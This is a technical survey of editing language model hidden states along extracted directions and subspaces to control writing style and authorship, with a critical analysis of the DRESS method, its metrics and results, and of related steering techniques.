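# Editing language model hidden states within extracted subspaces to change attributes such as authorship

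## Hidden states, subspaces and the three basic edits

Subspace editing is a family of methods for changing how a language model writes, or which properties of a text its output depends on, by altering the numbers the model computes internally. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. For every piece, it computes long lists of numbers called hidden states. These vary systematically with many properties of the text, such as whether a review is favourable, whether a statement is true, and perhaps whether a sentence sounds like Shakespeare. If the variation associated with a property lies along a few directions in the space of hidden states, one can shift the hidden states along those directions and leave their other components unchanged.

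People usually give a model a style by prompting or retraining it. In *Dressing Up LLM*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025) wanted chat models to answer in the style of Shakespeare or the Chinese novel *Dream of the Red Chamber*. They objected that written instructions describe a style too coarsely and that prompts full of examples grow long. Retraining works better, but a game with fifty characters would need fifty training runs. Swapping a set of vectors in an otherwise unchanged model takes far less computation.

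### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a starting vector for each. Each vector then passes through a stack of layers, 96 of them in GPT-3. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each layer as computing something from the current vector and adding the result to it, so the vector at any depth is the starting vector plus the output of every layer so far. This running sum is called the residual stream. This vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

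A layer has two parts. The attention part consists of heads that work in parallel and carry information from one token to another. A head computes a short vector from each token's residual stream, forms a weighted average of these short vectors, and expands the result to full length before adding it to the stream. The other part, a multilayer perceptron, transforms each token's vector on its own. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, write the contribution of the attention heads at layer l as

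xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + Σₕ Qₕ Attₕ(Pₕ xₗ)

where Pₕ compresses the stream into the small space of head h, often 64 or 128 numbers, Attₕ mixes in the other tokens, and Qₕ expands the result again.

The term "hidden state" therefore covers vectors in more than one place. Some methods edit the residual stream. Others, including that of Li and colleagues, edit the short vector inside a head, after Attₕ and before Qₕ, so they can skip heads that have little to do with the attribute. The additive design makes both kinds of edit easy. Tallini, Basile and colleagues (2026) point out in *Locus* that a vector injected into the stream has the same form as the output of one more head or perceptron, and that later layers process it in the same way.

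### Directions, subspaces and how to find them

A single entry of the residual stream need not mean anything. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the whole space and adjusting the weight matrices to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Researchers therefore look for attributes along directions, which combine many entries. A direction is a vector v of length 1. The coordinate of a hidden state h along v is the dot product v·h, the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. A subspace is the set of all combinations of a few directions b₁, …, bₖ. These are usually chosen perpendicular to one another, in which case the projection of h onto the subspace is (b₁·h)b₁ + … + (bₖ·h)bₖ. Subtracting this projection from h leaves a vector perpendicular to the subspace.

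Finding a direction usually starts with contrast pairs, each made of two texts that have the same content but differ in one attribute. The simplest method averages the hidden states for the texts on each side of the pairs and subtracts one average from the other. Another method trains a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the attribute from hidden states, and uses the direction along which the probe separates the two sides.

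Both recipes yield one vector, and one vector may be too little for something as composite as style. Singular value decomposition (SVD) extracts several directions at once. Subtract the two hidden states within each pair, and stack the differences as the rows of a matrix D. SVD rewrites this matrix as

D = σ₁s₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂s₂v₂ᵀ + …

Here v₁ is the direction along which the differences have the largest sum of squared coordinates, v₂ is the best such direction perpendicular to v₁, and so on. The singular value σᵢ is the total size of the differences along vᵢ, and the entries of sᵢ show how much each pair contributes to it. For example, if three pairs have the differences (3, 0, 0), (4, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), then v₁ = (1, 0, 0) with σ₁ = 5, and v₂ = (0, 1, 0) with σ₂ = 1. Keeping only v₁ retains 25/26 of the total squared length.

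Ma and colleagues keep the top K directions of such a decomposition and treat their span as the style subspace. However, SVD ranks directions by size, regardless of what they represent. If the Shakespearean half of the pairs also mentions more kings, a direction for kings can be among the top K. Tallini and colleagues raise the same problem with differences of averages, which reflect every property in which the two sets of texts differ.

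Editing methods that involve training often train an adapter. The common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), freezes a weight matrix W and learns a small correction BA, so that W′ = W + BA, where B has r columns and A has r rows. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million entries, while at r = 8 B and A have 65,536 in total. *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) uses r = 8. The correction depends on at most r directions of its input, so an SVD of a trained adapter gives the directions in the hidden states that the adapter learned to use. EDITORS uses this to find directions for content, then removes them while another adapter learns authorship.

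### Three edits

Let v be a direction linked to some attribute and h a hidden state. Most methods use one of three operations, or a mixture:

- adding along the direction, h′ = h + αv, where the number α is the editing strength;
- removing the projection, h′ = h − (v·h)v, also called deflation;
- setting the coordinate to a target c, h′ = h + (c − v·h)v.

If v = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and h = (2, 1, 5), the coordinate of h along v is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 5 = 2. The projection of h onto v is then 2v = (1.2, 1.6, 0).

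| Edit | Calculation | New hidden state | Coordinate along v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 3v | (2, 1, 5) + (1.8, 2.4, 0) | (3.8, 3.4, 5) | 5 |
| Remove the projection | (2, 1, 5) − (1.2, 1.6, 0) | (0.8, −0.6, 5) | 0 |
| Set the coordinate to 3 | (2, 1, 5) + (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (2.6, 1.8, 5) | 3 |

All three edits leave the last entry at 5 because v is zero there, and in general they change nothing perpendicular to v. The edits differ in how they affect many tokens. Suppose a second token's hidden state has coordinate −4 along v. Adding 3v moves it to −1, still on the wrong side of zero, and moves the first hidden state from 2 to 5, which may be too far. Removal takes both coordinates to 0 and setting takes both to 3, so these two edits erase any difference between the two tokens along v.

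When an edit uses a subspace instead of a single direction, removal subtracts the hidden state's whole projection onto the subspace, and addition can use a separate strength for each direction, as Ma and colleagues do. Li and colleagues measure the strength α in standard deviations of the hidden states along the direction, so that a given α produces a comparable shift in every attention head. They found no theoretical argument for the best α and searched for it by experiment, balancing truthful answers against helpful ones.

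### How far attributes are linear

All three edits assume that the attribute lies along linear directions. This is the linear representation hypothesis. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version, in which a network represents all the features it uses as linear directions, from a weak version, in which it represents at least some of them this way.

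Lee and colleagues list several counterexamples to the strong version. Days of the week and months of the year lie on circles in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, numbers in two-digit addition form a spiral, and token positions in an older type of network form nested shells. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) concludes that a strong claim of this kind is "almost certainly false" for transformer language models, but finds abundant evidence that linear directions approximate some features well enough to be useful. These exceptions affect some edits more than others. Removing the plane that contains a circle removes the circle, but no single vector added to every weekday moves each one to the next.

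The weak version has the opposite defect, since no counterexample can refute a claim about "some" features. Lee and colleagues therefore propose testing the hypothesis for one model, one location in it, one feature and one dataset at a time. Their best illustration is a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes on its hidden states predicted whether a square held a black or a white piece with only 62–75% accuracy, but predicted whether the piece belonged to the player to move or to the opponent with 99% accuracy. The hidden states did encode the pieces linearly, but relative to the player to move rather than by color.

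The literature tends to conflate the claim that a feature can be read linearly from the hidden states with the claim that the model uses that feature to produce its output. A probe can establish only the first. Establishing the second requires changing the hidden state and checking whether the output changes to match.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of linear features a hidden state can hold can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even if the model must also read them out linearly. But a space of d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions. Once features outnumber dimensions, some must overlap, and an edit along one will slightly change others.

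The hypothesis is less secure for style than for the standard examples. Lee and colleagues' overview of the evidence covers attributes from sentiment and refusal to the latitude of places, but not an author's style. The theoretical results they review apply only to the last layer, whereas steering experiments mostly work best in the middle layers, and nobody has yet explained why. Ma and colleagues also assume that style occupies a subspace perpendicular to meaning, reasoning that activations in very wide networks are approximately perpendicular with high probability. But even random concepts are nearly perpendicular in high-dimensional spaces, as Lee and colleagues note, so near-perpendicularity is poor evidence that any two attributes are separate in the model.

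### History, 2016–2023

These edits began with word embeddings, which assign each word one fixed vector whatever its context. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) took the differences within ten pairs such as she–he and woman–man, found that a single direction explained most of their variation, and removed the projection onto it from words that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse". The words "male" and "female" both lay on the female side of zero along this direction, so the method centres such pairs before balancing them. In 2019 Gonen and Goldberg showed that removals of this kind mostly hide the bias. In response, *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method that trains a linear classifier to recognise gender, removes the direction it relies on, and repeats the process with a new classifier trained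 on what is left. After 35 rounds the accuracy of a linear classifier had dropped from 100% to 49.3%, though a small nonlinear network still recovered gender 85.0% of the time. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reported that one well-chosen projection gave comparable protection against linear classifiers and disturbed the remaining space less, and LEACE later gave an exact formula for linear removal.

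In 2023, Li and colleagues applied the same geometry to text generation. They trained a probe on each attention head of the model LLaMA-7B to tell true answers from false ones. Many probes did no better than chance, but the best reached 83.3% accuracy. Shifting the activations of the heads with the most accurate probes towards the true side at every generated token raised the truthfulness of Alpaca, a fine-tuned LLaMA, from 32.5% to 65.1% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A second probe, constrained to be perpendicular to the first, still beat chance, an early sign that truthfulness occupies a subspace of more than one dimension. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, used only two prompts. They subtracted the hidden states for "Hate" from those for "Love", scaled the difference and added it to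 the residual stream, a technique they named activation addition. A similar vector for weddings, injected at the best layer, brought wedding words into more than 90% of GPT-2-XL's completions, against about 2% without it. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) then named the wider field in *Representation Engineering* and divided it into reading and control, a division that the survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) keeps.

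### Style, content and authorship

Truth and sentiment at least allow fairly clean contrasts. An author's style does not. Ma and colleagues define language style as the manner of expressing a meaning, but no author's collected works contain manner by itself. Wang and colleagues put the difficulty in terms of two probability distributions. Author a has a content distribution C_a, which describes what the author tends to write about, and an expression distribution S_a(t | c), which gives the probability that the author would put content c into the words t. The texts we can collect follow the mixture

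T_a(t) = ∫ S_a(t | c) dC_a(c)

and more samples from this mixture do not reveal which regularities come from favourite topics and which from manner. Among the thirty Project Gutenberg authors in their literary experiments, H. G. Wells is the only one whom they class under speculative science fiction. A model could pick out Wells by the time machines, whatever the sentences sound like. The obvious remedy would be a corpus in which different authors express the same content, but Wang and colleagues report a lack of real-world datasets of this kind, which is why researchers so often have a language model rewrite an author's passages in plain prose.

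How much this matters depends on the task. In authorship attribution, the model receives a passage and selects the author with the highest probability P(a | t) from a fixed list. In style imitation, it receives an author's name and writes a new passage in that author's style, sometimes with prescribed content. Topic is a legitimate clue for attribution while authors keep to their usual subjects, but it is misleading when they take up new ones. In imitation, a model that has learned an author's topics along with the style may reproduce passages from its training data, or replace the story the user asked for with one the author would have been more likely to write. Removing topic information completely can therefore reduce an attribution model's accuracy somewhat, but losing that information matters less for an imitation model when the user supplies the content.

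## Adding a style: from paired texts to edited attention heads

DRESS, a method Ma and colleagues developed for chat models, starts by rewriting an author's lines in plain prose. It then compares a model's activations on the original and rewritten lines, picks the attention heads where the two are easiest to tell apart, and finds a subspace in each of those heads. While the model writes, DRESS shifts the activations within those subspaces. The two target styles are the language of Shakespeare's plays and the dialogue of *Dream of the Red Chamber*, an eighteenth-century novel that mixes classical and vernacular Chinese.

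### Making the pairs

Each training item has a question, an answer in the target style and an answer in ordinary modern language. For Shakespeare, Ma and colleagues took short exchanges between two characters, used the first line as the question and the reply as the stylised answer, and had GPT-4 turn the reply into modern English. They prompted GPT-4 to preserve the meaning and convert the sentence as a whole instead of word by word.

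People rarely talk to a chatbot the way characters in the plays talk to each other, so training only on pairs from the plays would tie the style to unusual questions. Ma and colleagues added questions and ordinary answers from MOSS, a general collection of chat data. For these, GPT-4 worked in the opposite direction, rewriting the ordinary answers in the target style with a few lines from the plays in its prompt. Such pairs make up about half of the roughly 4,000 training pairs for Shakespeare and 1,500 of the 4,089 for the Chinese novel.

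GPT-4 wrote the modern side of the pairs from the plays and the stylised side of the pairs from MOSS, so a classifier could not separate the two sides across the whole dataset just by recognising GPT-4's wording. A drawback is that half of the "Shakespeare" in the data is GPT-4's imitation of him.

The texts in each pair also differ in content as well as style. In *King Lear*, Oswald says he is out of breath, and Kent replies that this is no wonder, since Oswald has exerted his valour so much. GPT-4's version begins "No wonder you've been acting so brave", which makes the bravery unsurprising instead of the breathlessness and loses the joke. In the pairs from MOSS, a travel budget of $2,000 becomes a purse of two thousand crowns, and the technology that powers a city becomes "magick". A vector computed from these pairs will probably encode some content related to crowns and magic along with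 the grammar. The lines from the plays also keep old spellings such as "haue" and "feele", which alone might be enough to distinguish the two texts in many pairs.

### Reading the activations and choosing the heads

DRESS gives the model each question followed by one of its two answers and records the activation u, the short vector inside each attention head, at the last token. It uses the last token because the model has processed the whole answer by then. Ma and colleagues edit attention heads rather than perceptrons because earlier studies associate attention with properties of language and perceptrons with reasoning.

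The last token may be a poor place to measure style. In *Causal-Steer*, Wang, Yao and Chen (2026) tested this choice with a vector that makes explanations more technical or simpler. When they averaged activations over all tokens of the answer, GPT-4.1 rated the difficulty of the steered answers at 8.42 out of 10 in the technical direction and 2.77 in the simple one. With the last token alone, the ratings were 4.26 and 4.73, so the vector hardly worked. Their experiment edited perceptron outputs, and technicality is very different from literary style, so DRESS may not be affected as much. However, DRESS computes its directions from the last tokens of finished answers but applies them at every token of an answer in progress.

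To choose heads, DRESS trains a linear probe on each one to distinguish the stylised answers from the ordinary ones. It trains the probe on four fifths of the data and uses the probe's accuracy on the remaining fifth as the head's score. DRESS edits the 64 highest-scoring heads, which are found in all layers of the model.

Li and colleagues chose heads in the same way for truthfulness, and two recent studies have found cases where the criterion fails. One of them, *RealControlBench* (2026), a benchmark for fine-grained control of language models, includes a task on which 650 heads classified every validation example correctly. The method of Li and colleagues edits only 48 heads, so these were chosen by an arbitrary tie-breaking rule. The edited model then got 0.0% of the test cases right. The validation set was so small that one example changed a head's accuracy by 2.5 percentage points.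 DRESS has a much larger set of about 800 pairs, but a larger set does not help if the two sides are too easy to separate, and old spelling could make them so.

*COMPASS* (2026) attributes such failures to the gap noted in section 1, that a probe can read a property from activations that have no effect on the output. On the MATH-500 set of mathematics problems, steering the heads with the most accurate probes for correct reasoning lowered accuracy from 40.8% to 23.6% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 53.8% to 30.6% for Qwen3-4B. *COMPASS* instead ranks heads by how much their contribution shifts the model's scores for the next token, and steering the top-ranked heads raised accuracy on several sets of short-answer problems.

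Neither study concerns style, and DRESS's results show that editing its 64 heads together changes how the model writes. However, Ma and colleagues did not compare these heads with 64 chosen at random or by their effect on the output, so it is unclear how much the probes contribute.

### The edit

In each chosen head, DRESS applies the singular value decomposition from section 1 to the differences between stylised and ordinary activations and keeps the top K = 16 directions v₁, …, v₁₆. During generation it replaces the activation u at every token with

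u′ = u + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + α₁₆v₁₆

and passes u′ to the head's output matrix, Qₕ in section 1. Everything else in the layer runs as before.

Each direction has its own strength αᵢ. Let δ be the average difference between stylised and ordinary activations over all training pairs, and let m be the average activation for the stylised answers. Then

- the global strength is βᵢ = δ·vᵢ;
- the per-token factor is γᵢ = cos(m − u, vᵢ);
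- the strength that DRESS applies is αᵢ = λ(1 + γᵢ)βᵢ.

The global strength βᵢ is how far the style moves activations along vᵢ on average. The per-token factor depends on where the current activation lies. The vector m − u points from the current activation to the average for the target style, and γᵢ is the cosine of the angle between this vector and vᵢ, so 1 + γᵢ lies between 0 and 2. The number λ scales the whole edit, and Ma and colleagues set it to 3.

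Suppose a head has three dimensions and DRESS keeps v₁ = (1, 0, 0) and v₂ = (0, 1, 0). Let the average difference be δ = (4, 1, 0.5) and let λ = 1. Then β₁ = 4 and β₂ = 1, and DRESS discards the 0.5 along the third axis. For a token with m − u = (3, −4, 0), a vector of length 5, the factors are γ₁ = 0.6 and γ₂ = −0.8. The strengths are (1 + 0.6) × 4 = 6.4 and (1 − 0.8) × 1 = 0.2, so DRESS adds (6.4, 0.2, 0). For a token with m − u = (−3, 4, 0), it adds (1.6, 1.8, 0).

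### What the extra directions contribute

Ma and colleagues argue that a single direction cannot capture something as intricate as style, and they present the subspace as the remedy. The formulas bear this out only in part. Without the per-token factor, αᵢ = λβᵢ and the edit becomes

λ[(δ·v₁)v₁ + … + (δ·v₁₆)v₁₆],

which is λ times the projection of δ onto the subspace. In the example this is (4, 1, 0) for every token. One could compute this vector once, throw the sixteen directions away and get the same output. The choice of K then determines only how much of δ survives the projection, and keeping all directions would give back λδ, the plain difference of averages. Anything the sixteen directions do beyond trimming that one vector, they do through γ.

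The per-token factor multiplies βᵢ, so it has little effect along directions where βᵢ is near zero. For example, if two pairs have the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1), the decomposition gives v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0, 1). The average difference is (3, 0), so β₂ = 0 and DRESS never moves an activation along v₂, whatever the token. Similarly, if GPT-4 lengthened half of the sentences and shortened the other half, sentence length could easily be among the top sixteen directions and still receive almost no edit.

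The squares of the factors γᵢ also sum to at most 1, because the vᵢ are perpendicular and have length 1. If the gap between the current activation and m were spread evenly over all sixteen directions, no factor could exceed 0.25 in size, and every strength would be at most a quarter of its global value. The part of m − u that lies outside the subspace, such as a difference in subject matter, reduces the factors further. Since γᵢ is a cosine, it depends on the direction of the gap but not on its length. Two tokens whose gaps to m point the same way therefore receive the same edit, even if one gap is ten times as large. By contrast, the third edit in Section 1 sets a coordinate to a target, so the size of the change depends on how far the coordinate is from that target.

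### An arbitrary sign

Singular value decomposition does not determine which way a direction points. Replacing vᵢ with −vᵢ and sᵢ with −sᵢ leaves the product σᵢsᵢvᵢᵀ unchanged, so software may return either version. The fixed part of DRESS's edit stays the same because reversing vᵢ also reverses βᵢ, which leaves βᵢvᵢ unchanged. But γᵢ also changes sign, so the edit along that direction changes from λ(1 + γᵢ)βᵢvᵢ to λ(1 − γᵢ)βᵢvᵢ.

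In the example, reversing v₁ gives β₁ = −4 and γ₁ = −0.6. DRESS then adds 1.6 along the first axis instead of 6.4, even though the model, data and token are the same. A token that falls short of the target style gets a stronger push if βᵢ is positive, as Ma and colleagues intend, but a weaker one if βᵢ is negative. A negative βᵢ also strengthens the push on a token that has already overshot.

One line of code can fix this by reversing every vᵢ for which βᵢ is negative. The pseudocode in the paper's appendix repeats the formulas without this step. The instructions for the released code, *DRESS LLM*, describe the strength as adapting during inference but include no rule for signs either, though the code itself might contain one. The later method in *StyliTruth* (Shen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem because its strength is proportional to (m − u)·vᵢ, so the sign of vᵢ cancels when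 the strength multiplies vᵢ.

### How Ma and colleagues score the answers

The tests use 400 questions for each style, half of them from the literary source and half from the general chat data. Ma and colleagues compute three scores:

- **Style intensity** is the share of answers that a separate classifier assigns to the target style. The classifier is a BERT model, a small language model of an older type, fine-tuned on stylised and ordinary answers.
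- **Semantic preservation** is the average cosine similarity between the edited model's answer and the unedited model's answer to the same question, after an embedding model has turned both into vectors.
- **Fluency** is 1/(1 + log PPL), where PPL is the perplexity of the answer under the unedited model. Perplexity is low when the model assigns a high probability to each successive token, and its minimum is 1.

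The overall score is the product of the three, so it is low if any one of them is low. An unedited model would have perfect semantic preservation but an overall score near zero, because almost none of its answers would pass for Shakespeare. A perfect overall score is neither possible nor desirable. It would require answers with the same meaning vector as the modern ones and a perplexity of 1, but archaic phrasing is bound to be less predictable for a model that would have written modern prose. The fluency scores of 33.9% and 42.4% in the table below correspond to perplexities of about 7 and 4.

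Separately, GPT-4 rated every answer from 0 to 10, following instructions to consider whether the language resembled that of the plays or the novel and whether the answer responded to the question. It was not asked to judge whether the answer matched what the unedited model would have said.

### Results on Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat

Ma and colleagues compared DRESS with a three-example prompt, plain fine-tuning, and four earlier editing methods. Mean-Centring adds the average difference between paired activations. RepE, from Zou and colleagues, adds the main component of the differences. ITI, the Inference-Time Intervention of Li and colleagues, edits 64 heads here, as DRESS does. Truth Forest combines several probe directions that training pushes towards being perpendicular. The table gives Ma and colleagues' published results. All scores are percentages except the GPT-4 ratings.

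| Method | Product, Chinese | GPT-4, Chinese | Style, Chinese | Meaning, Chinese | Fluency, Chinese | Product, Shakespeare | GPT-4, Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRESS | 29.1 | 7.96 | 97.0 | 70.8 | 42.4 | 28.9 | 8.85 |
| DRESS without γ | 23.8 | 7.71 | 89.0 | 70.9 | 37.8 | 26.9 | 8.63 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 23.5 | 7.19 | 85.3 | 69.0 | 40.0 | 24.5 | 8.08 |
| Truth Forest | 23.4 | 6.96 | 99.0 | 69.7 | 33.9 | 26.8 | 8.73 |
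| Prompt with three examples | 22.7 | 7.48 | 93.0 | 66.2 | 36.8 | 25.9 | 8.58 |
| ITI | 21.8 | 7.64 | 84.7 | 70.3 | 36.7 | 25.5 | 8.60 |
| RepE | 16.7 | 5.64 | 58.5 | 67.7 | 42.2 | 21.1 | 6.91 |
| Mean-Centring | 15.5 | 5.63 | 77.5 | 63.6 | 31.4 | 23.9 | 8.26 |

DRESS has the highest product and the highest GPT-4 rating for both styles. On the Chinese novel, its product is 29.1, compared with 23.5 for plain fine-tuning, the best baseline, and more than half of that lead comes from style intensity. On Shakespeare, its product is 28.9, compared with 26.8 for Truth Forest. Almost all of that difference comes from meaning and fluency, because nearly every method has a style intensity between 94.5% and 99.5%.

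The row without γ shows the fixed version of the edit, which uses one trimmed vector per head. Its products exceed those of the best baselines by 0.3 and 0.1 points, and its GPT-4 rating on Shakespeare is lower than Truth Forest's. Almost all of DRESS's advantage therefore comes from γ, the per-token factor, whose sign is undetermined.

With the factor, style intensity on the Chinese set rose from 89.0% to 97.0% and fluency from 37.8% to 42.4%. A stronger edit would normally raise style intensity at the expense of fluency, so the factor seems to do more on this set than change the average strength of the edit. The comparison would be worth repeating with every vᵢ deliberately pointed towards the style and then away from it.

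The two overall measures rank some of the baselines differently. On the Chinese set, Truth Forest has a higher product than ITI, 23.4 against 21.8, but GPT-4 rated ITI at 7.64 and Truth Forest at only 6.96. The four best baselines by product are plain fine-tuning, Truth Forest, the prompt and ITI, in that order, while GPT-4's ratings put them in the order ITI, the prompt, plain fine-tuning and Truth Forest. Truth Forest's product is high because its style intensity of 99.0% outweighs its fluency score, which is lower than any but Mean-Centring's. GPT-4's ratings apparently depended more on how the answers read. DRESS comes first on both measures, but which method comes second depends on the measure.

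Small differences in score are weak evidence that one method is better than another. When Ma and colleagues used only half of the Chinese training pairs, DRESS's GPT-4 rating rose from 7.96 to 8.02. More data should not make the method worse, so a difference of 0.06 is probably noise, and DRESS leads Truth Forest on Shakespeare by only 0.12. Ma and colleagues also chose the number of heads, the editing strength and other settings by grid search, but their data are split only into training and test sets. If the search used the test questions, the scores of all the tuned methods are somewhat too high.

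The question in one sample is which of "these tourist attractions" is the most visited, but it doesn't include a list. The unedited model's response is a request for the list. With DRESS, the response is the same request in mock-Elizabethan English. With ITI, the response lists the Great Wall of China, the Colosseum and the "Parke Royal of olde Londinium" as candidates, so in this case the edit changed the content as well as the style.

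### Other models, less data and other settings

The pattern was similar on LLaMA-3-8B, though Ma and colleagues compared DRESS only with ITI and prompting. For the Chinese novel, the products were 25.1 for DRESS, 21.2 for ITI and 10.6 for the prompt, which produced the right style in only 38.8% of answers. Ma and colleagues suspect that the model's training data contained too little text of this kind. For Shakespeare, whose work is common in English training data, the prompt reached 28.0, ITI 31.4 and DRESS 32.7. Editing seems to help more when a prompt alone is not enough. The results also depend on the questions. When Shen and colleagues ran DRESS on Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat with questions from TruthfulQA, its products were only 10.5 for the Chinese style and 20.4 for Shakespeare.

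DRESS needs few training pairs. Its product was 27.9 with a tenth of the Chinese training set and still 24.7 with a hundredth, about 40 pairs. A prompt with 40 examples scored 22.6, no better than a prompt with three. Forty pairs are hardly enough to estimate sixteen directions in each head precisely, but they may well be enough for the average difference that sets the βᵢ.

Ma and colleagues also varied the editing strength from 1 to 5 on the Chinese set. For both DRESS and ITI, the product first rose and then fell, because a stronger edit adds style at first but the loss of meaning and fluency later outweighs the gain. DRESS stayed ahead of ITI at every setting and lost less meaning and fluency. However, the two methods use different scales. ITI measures strength in standard deviations of the activations, whereas DRESS's λ multiplies the average difference between the styles. At λ = 3 and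 γ = 0, DRESS moves an activation three times as far along the subspace as the average distance between ordinary and stylised answers. An activation that started at the ordinary average would land well beyond the stylised average. Perhaps the edit has to be this large because it changes only 64 heads.

DRESS's scores were fairly stable between 32 and 128 edited heads, while ITI's output lost meaning and fluency as the number grew. Ma and colleagues explain that each additional head has less to do with style and that the subspace filters out the irrelevant part of its activations. Their explanation is plausible, and the result is the paper's best evidence that the projection is itself useful. But the comparison used the full version of DRESS, so the per-token factor could also be responsible for the stability.

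### One direction from a system prompt

DRESS needs texts in the target style. *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing* (Xu and Sheng, 2026) instead uses a system prompt that demands the style, such as pessimism or verse. Xu and Sheng run 10,000 harmless instructions through the model with and without this prompt. At each layer, they average the differences between the two runs' residual streams at the last token and scale the average to length 1, which gives a direction r. GPT-4 then compares sample outputs and picks the layer whose r works best.

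They write this direction into the weights. For every matrix W that feeds the residual stream, the new matrix is

W′ = W ± α r rᵀW

with a plus sign to strengthen the style and a minus sign to suppress it. If y is the output of W, then the output of W′ is y ± α(r·y)r. The edit thus multiplies the coordinate of y along r by 1 + α or 1 − α. With the minus sign and α = 1 this is the removal of a projection described in section 1. With the plus sign and the values that Xu and Sheng found best, between 1.1 and 1.4, the coordinate grows to between 2.1 and 2.4 times its size.

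Unlike adding a vector, this edit magnifies whatever the layer already outputs along r, whether positive or negative, and has no effect where that output is zero. Because r appears twice in the formula, r and −r produce the same edit. If the directions for "happy" and "sad" were exact opposites, the formula would produce the same model for both. Elsewhere, Xu and Sheng describe their edit as injecting a style vector, which would avoid this problem, but their printed formula does not inject one.

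Xu and Sheng tested eight styles on LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, including happy, concise, French and rap. GPT-4 judged that 95% of the edited model's answers had the requested style and rated their overall quality 7.13 out of 10. An ordinary system prompt did better, with 99% and 7.62, although Xu and Sheng write that their edit yields "substantially higher style adherence" than system prompts. The edit did beat a system prompt when pessimistic and poetic vectors were combined, with 95% adherence against 75%. It was also sensitive to its strength, α. At α = 1.0, adherence was only 45%, less than half the rate at slightly larger values.

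The main attraction is that the edited model needs no extra prompt or computation when it runs. The method is limited for authorship because the direction comes from the model's own response to an instruction, so it is unlikely to contain more of a style than the instruction already evokes. Xu and Sheng found that their vectors worked for broad qualities such as mood, language or verse, but failed for specific characters. For example, a vector for a botanist who specialises in subtropical orchids produced inconsistent answers that lacked the expertise a prompt brought out.

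### A style vector from an adapter

Wang, Yao and Chen start from real texts but do not need them in pairs. They train an adapter of rank 8 on texts in one style, with an additional training objective that pulls the hidden states for texts of the same style together and pushes those for the other style away. Then they run the same text through the model with and without the adapter and subtract. For a text t, the difference is

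Δ(t) = f(adapted model, t) − f(original model, t)

where f averages the perceptron outputs at one layer over the tokens of the answer. Since t is the same on both sides, no difference in content between two texts can enter the result. If they have trained adapters for two opposite styles, they reverse the sign of the second set of differences and pool the two.

To turn many differences into one vector, they keep the top eight principal components and take the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the differences. Unlike an average, it changes little when a few texts give extreme values. During generation, they add a multiple of this vector to the perceptron outputs of several layers, 18 to 23 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A negative multiple pushes the style the other way. The method uses a subspace to clean up the data, but the final edit is again a single fixed vector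 per layer, much like DRESS without γ.

On technical difficulty, the adapter method did modestly better than a plain difference of averages between the two kinds of text. It scored 8.42 in the technical direction and 2.77 in the simple one, compared with 8.00 and 2.85 for the difference of averages, provided that baseline also averaged over all tokens. The gap was wider for formality, where GPT-4.1 rated the adapter method's formal answers 8.61 and the baseline's 6.83. Three annotators also did a blind comparison of answers to 50 questions from the adapter-derived vector, this baseline and a method that blends adapters. They chose the adapter-derived vector as best in 65.3% of cases for technical answers and 59.3% for simple ones.

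The most relevant result for authorship comes from a version trained only on simple answers, with no text in the opposite style and no additional training objective. It did almost as well, with ratings of 8.40 and 2.80. An author's collected works are this kind of data, with plenty of text in one style and no counterpart in another. DRESS would need GPT-4 to write the counterpart, with errors of the kind that the lines from *King Lear* illustrate.

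Using the same text twice does not remove the effects of content, because the adapter learns whatever makes its training texts predictable, and Δ(t) contains all of it. Wang, Yao and Chen assume that content effects vary from one text to the next, so that the principal components and the median filter them out. That is reasonable when the training texts are simple answers to questions on every subject. But an adapter trained on H. G. Wells would presumably shift the model towards time machines on nearly every input, and the procedure would keep that shift because it is designed to keep whatever all the differences share.

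## Steering towards a particular author

DRESS needs separate paired texts and edited heads for each of its two styles. Repeating this for every user of a writing assistant with thousands of users would be too much work, so other methods describe each writer more compactly. Some store one steering vector per person. LITERARYBIGFIVE instead defines five stylistic axes once and gives each author a position on them, much as personality tests do with people.

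### StyleVector: one vector per writer

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering*, introduced StyleVector. It starts from a user's past texts y₁, …, yₙ and the requests x₁, …, xₙ behind them, such as news articles and the headlines the user wrote for them. There are three steps:

1. GPT-3.5 answers each request xᵢ without seeing the user's text, which gives a neutral reply ŷᵢ.
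2. Llama-2-7B-chat, the model that StyleVector steers, reads each request followed by the user's text and then the same request followed by the neutral reply. The user's vector is the average difference between the hidden states at the last token, s = (1/n) Σᵢ [h(xᵢ, yᵢ) − h(xᵢ, ŷᵢ)].
3. While the model writes something new, StyleVector adds αs to the residual stream at one layer, at every generated token.

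The neutral reply answers the same request as the user's text, but its content may differ. If a reviewer always complains about delivery times and GPT-3.5 never does, the subtraction leaves delivery times in the vector.

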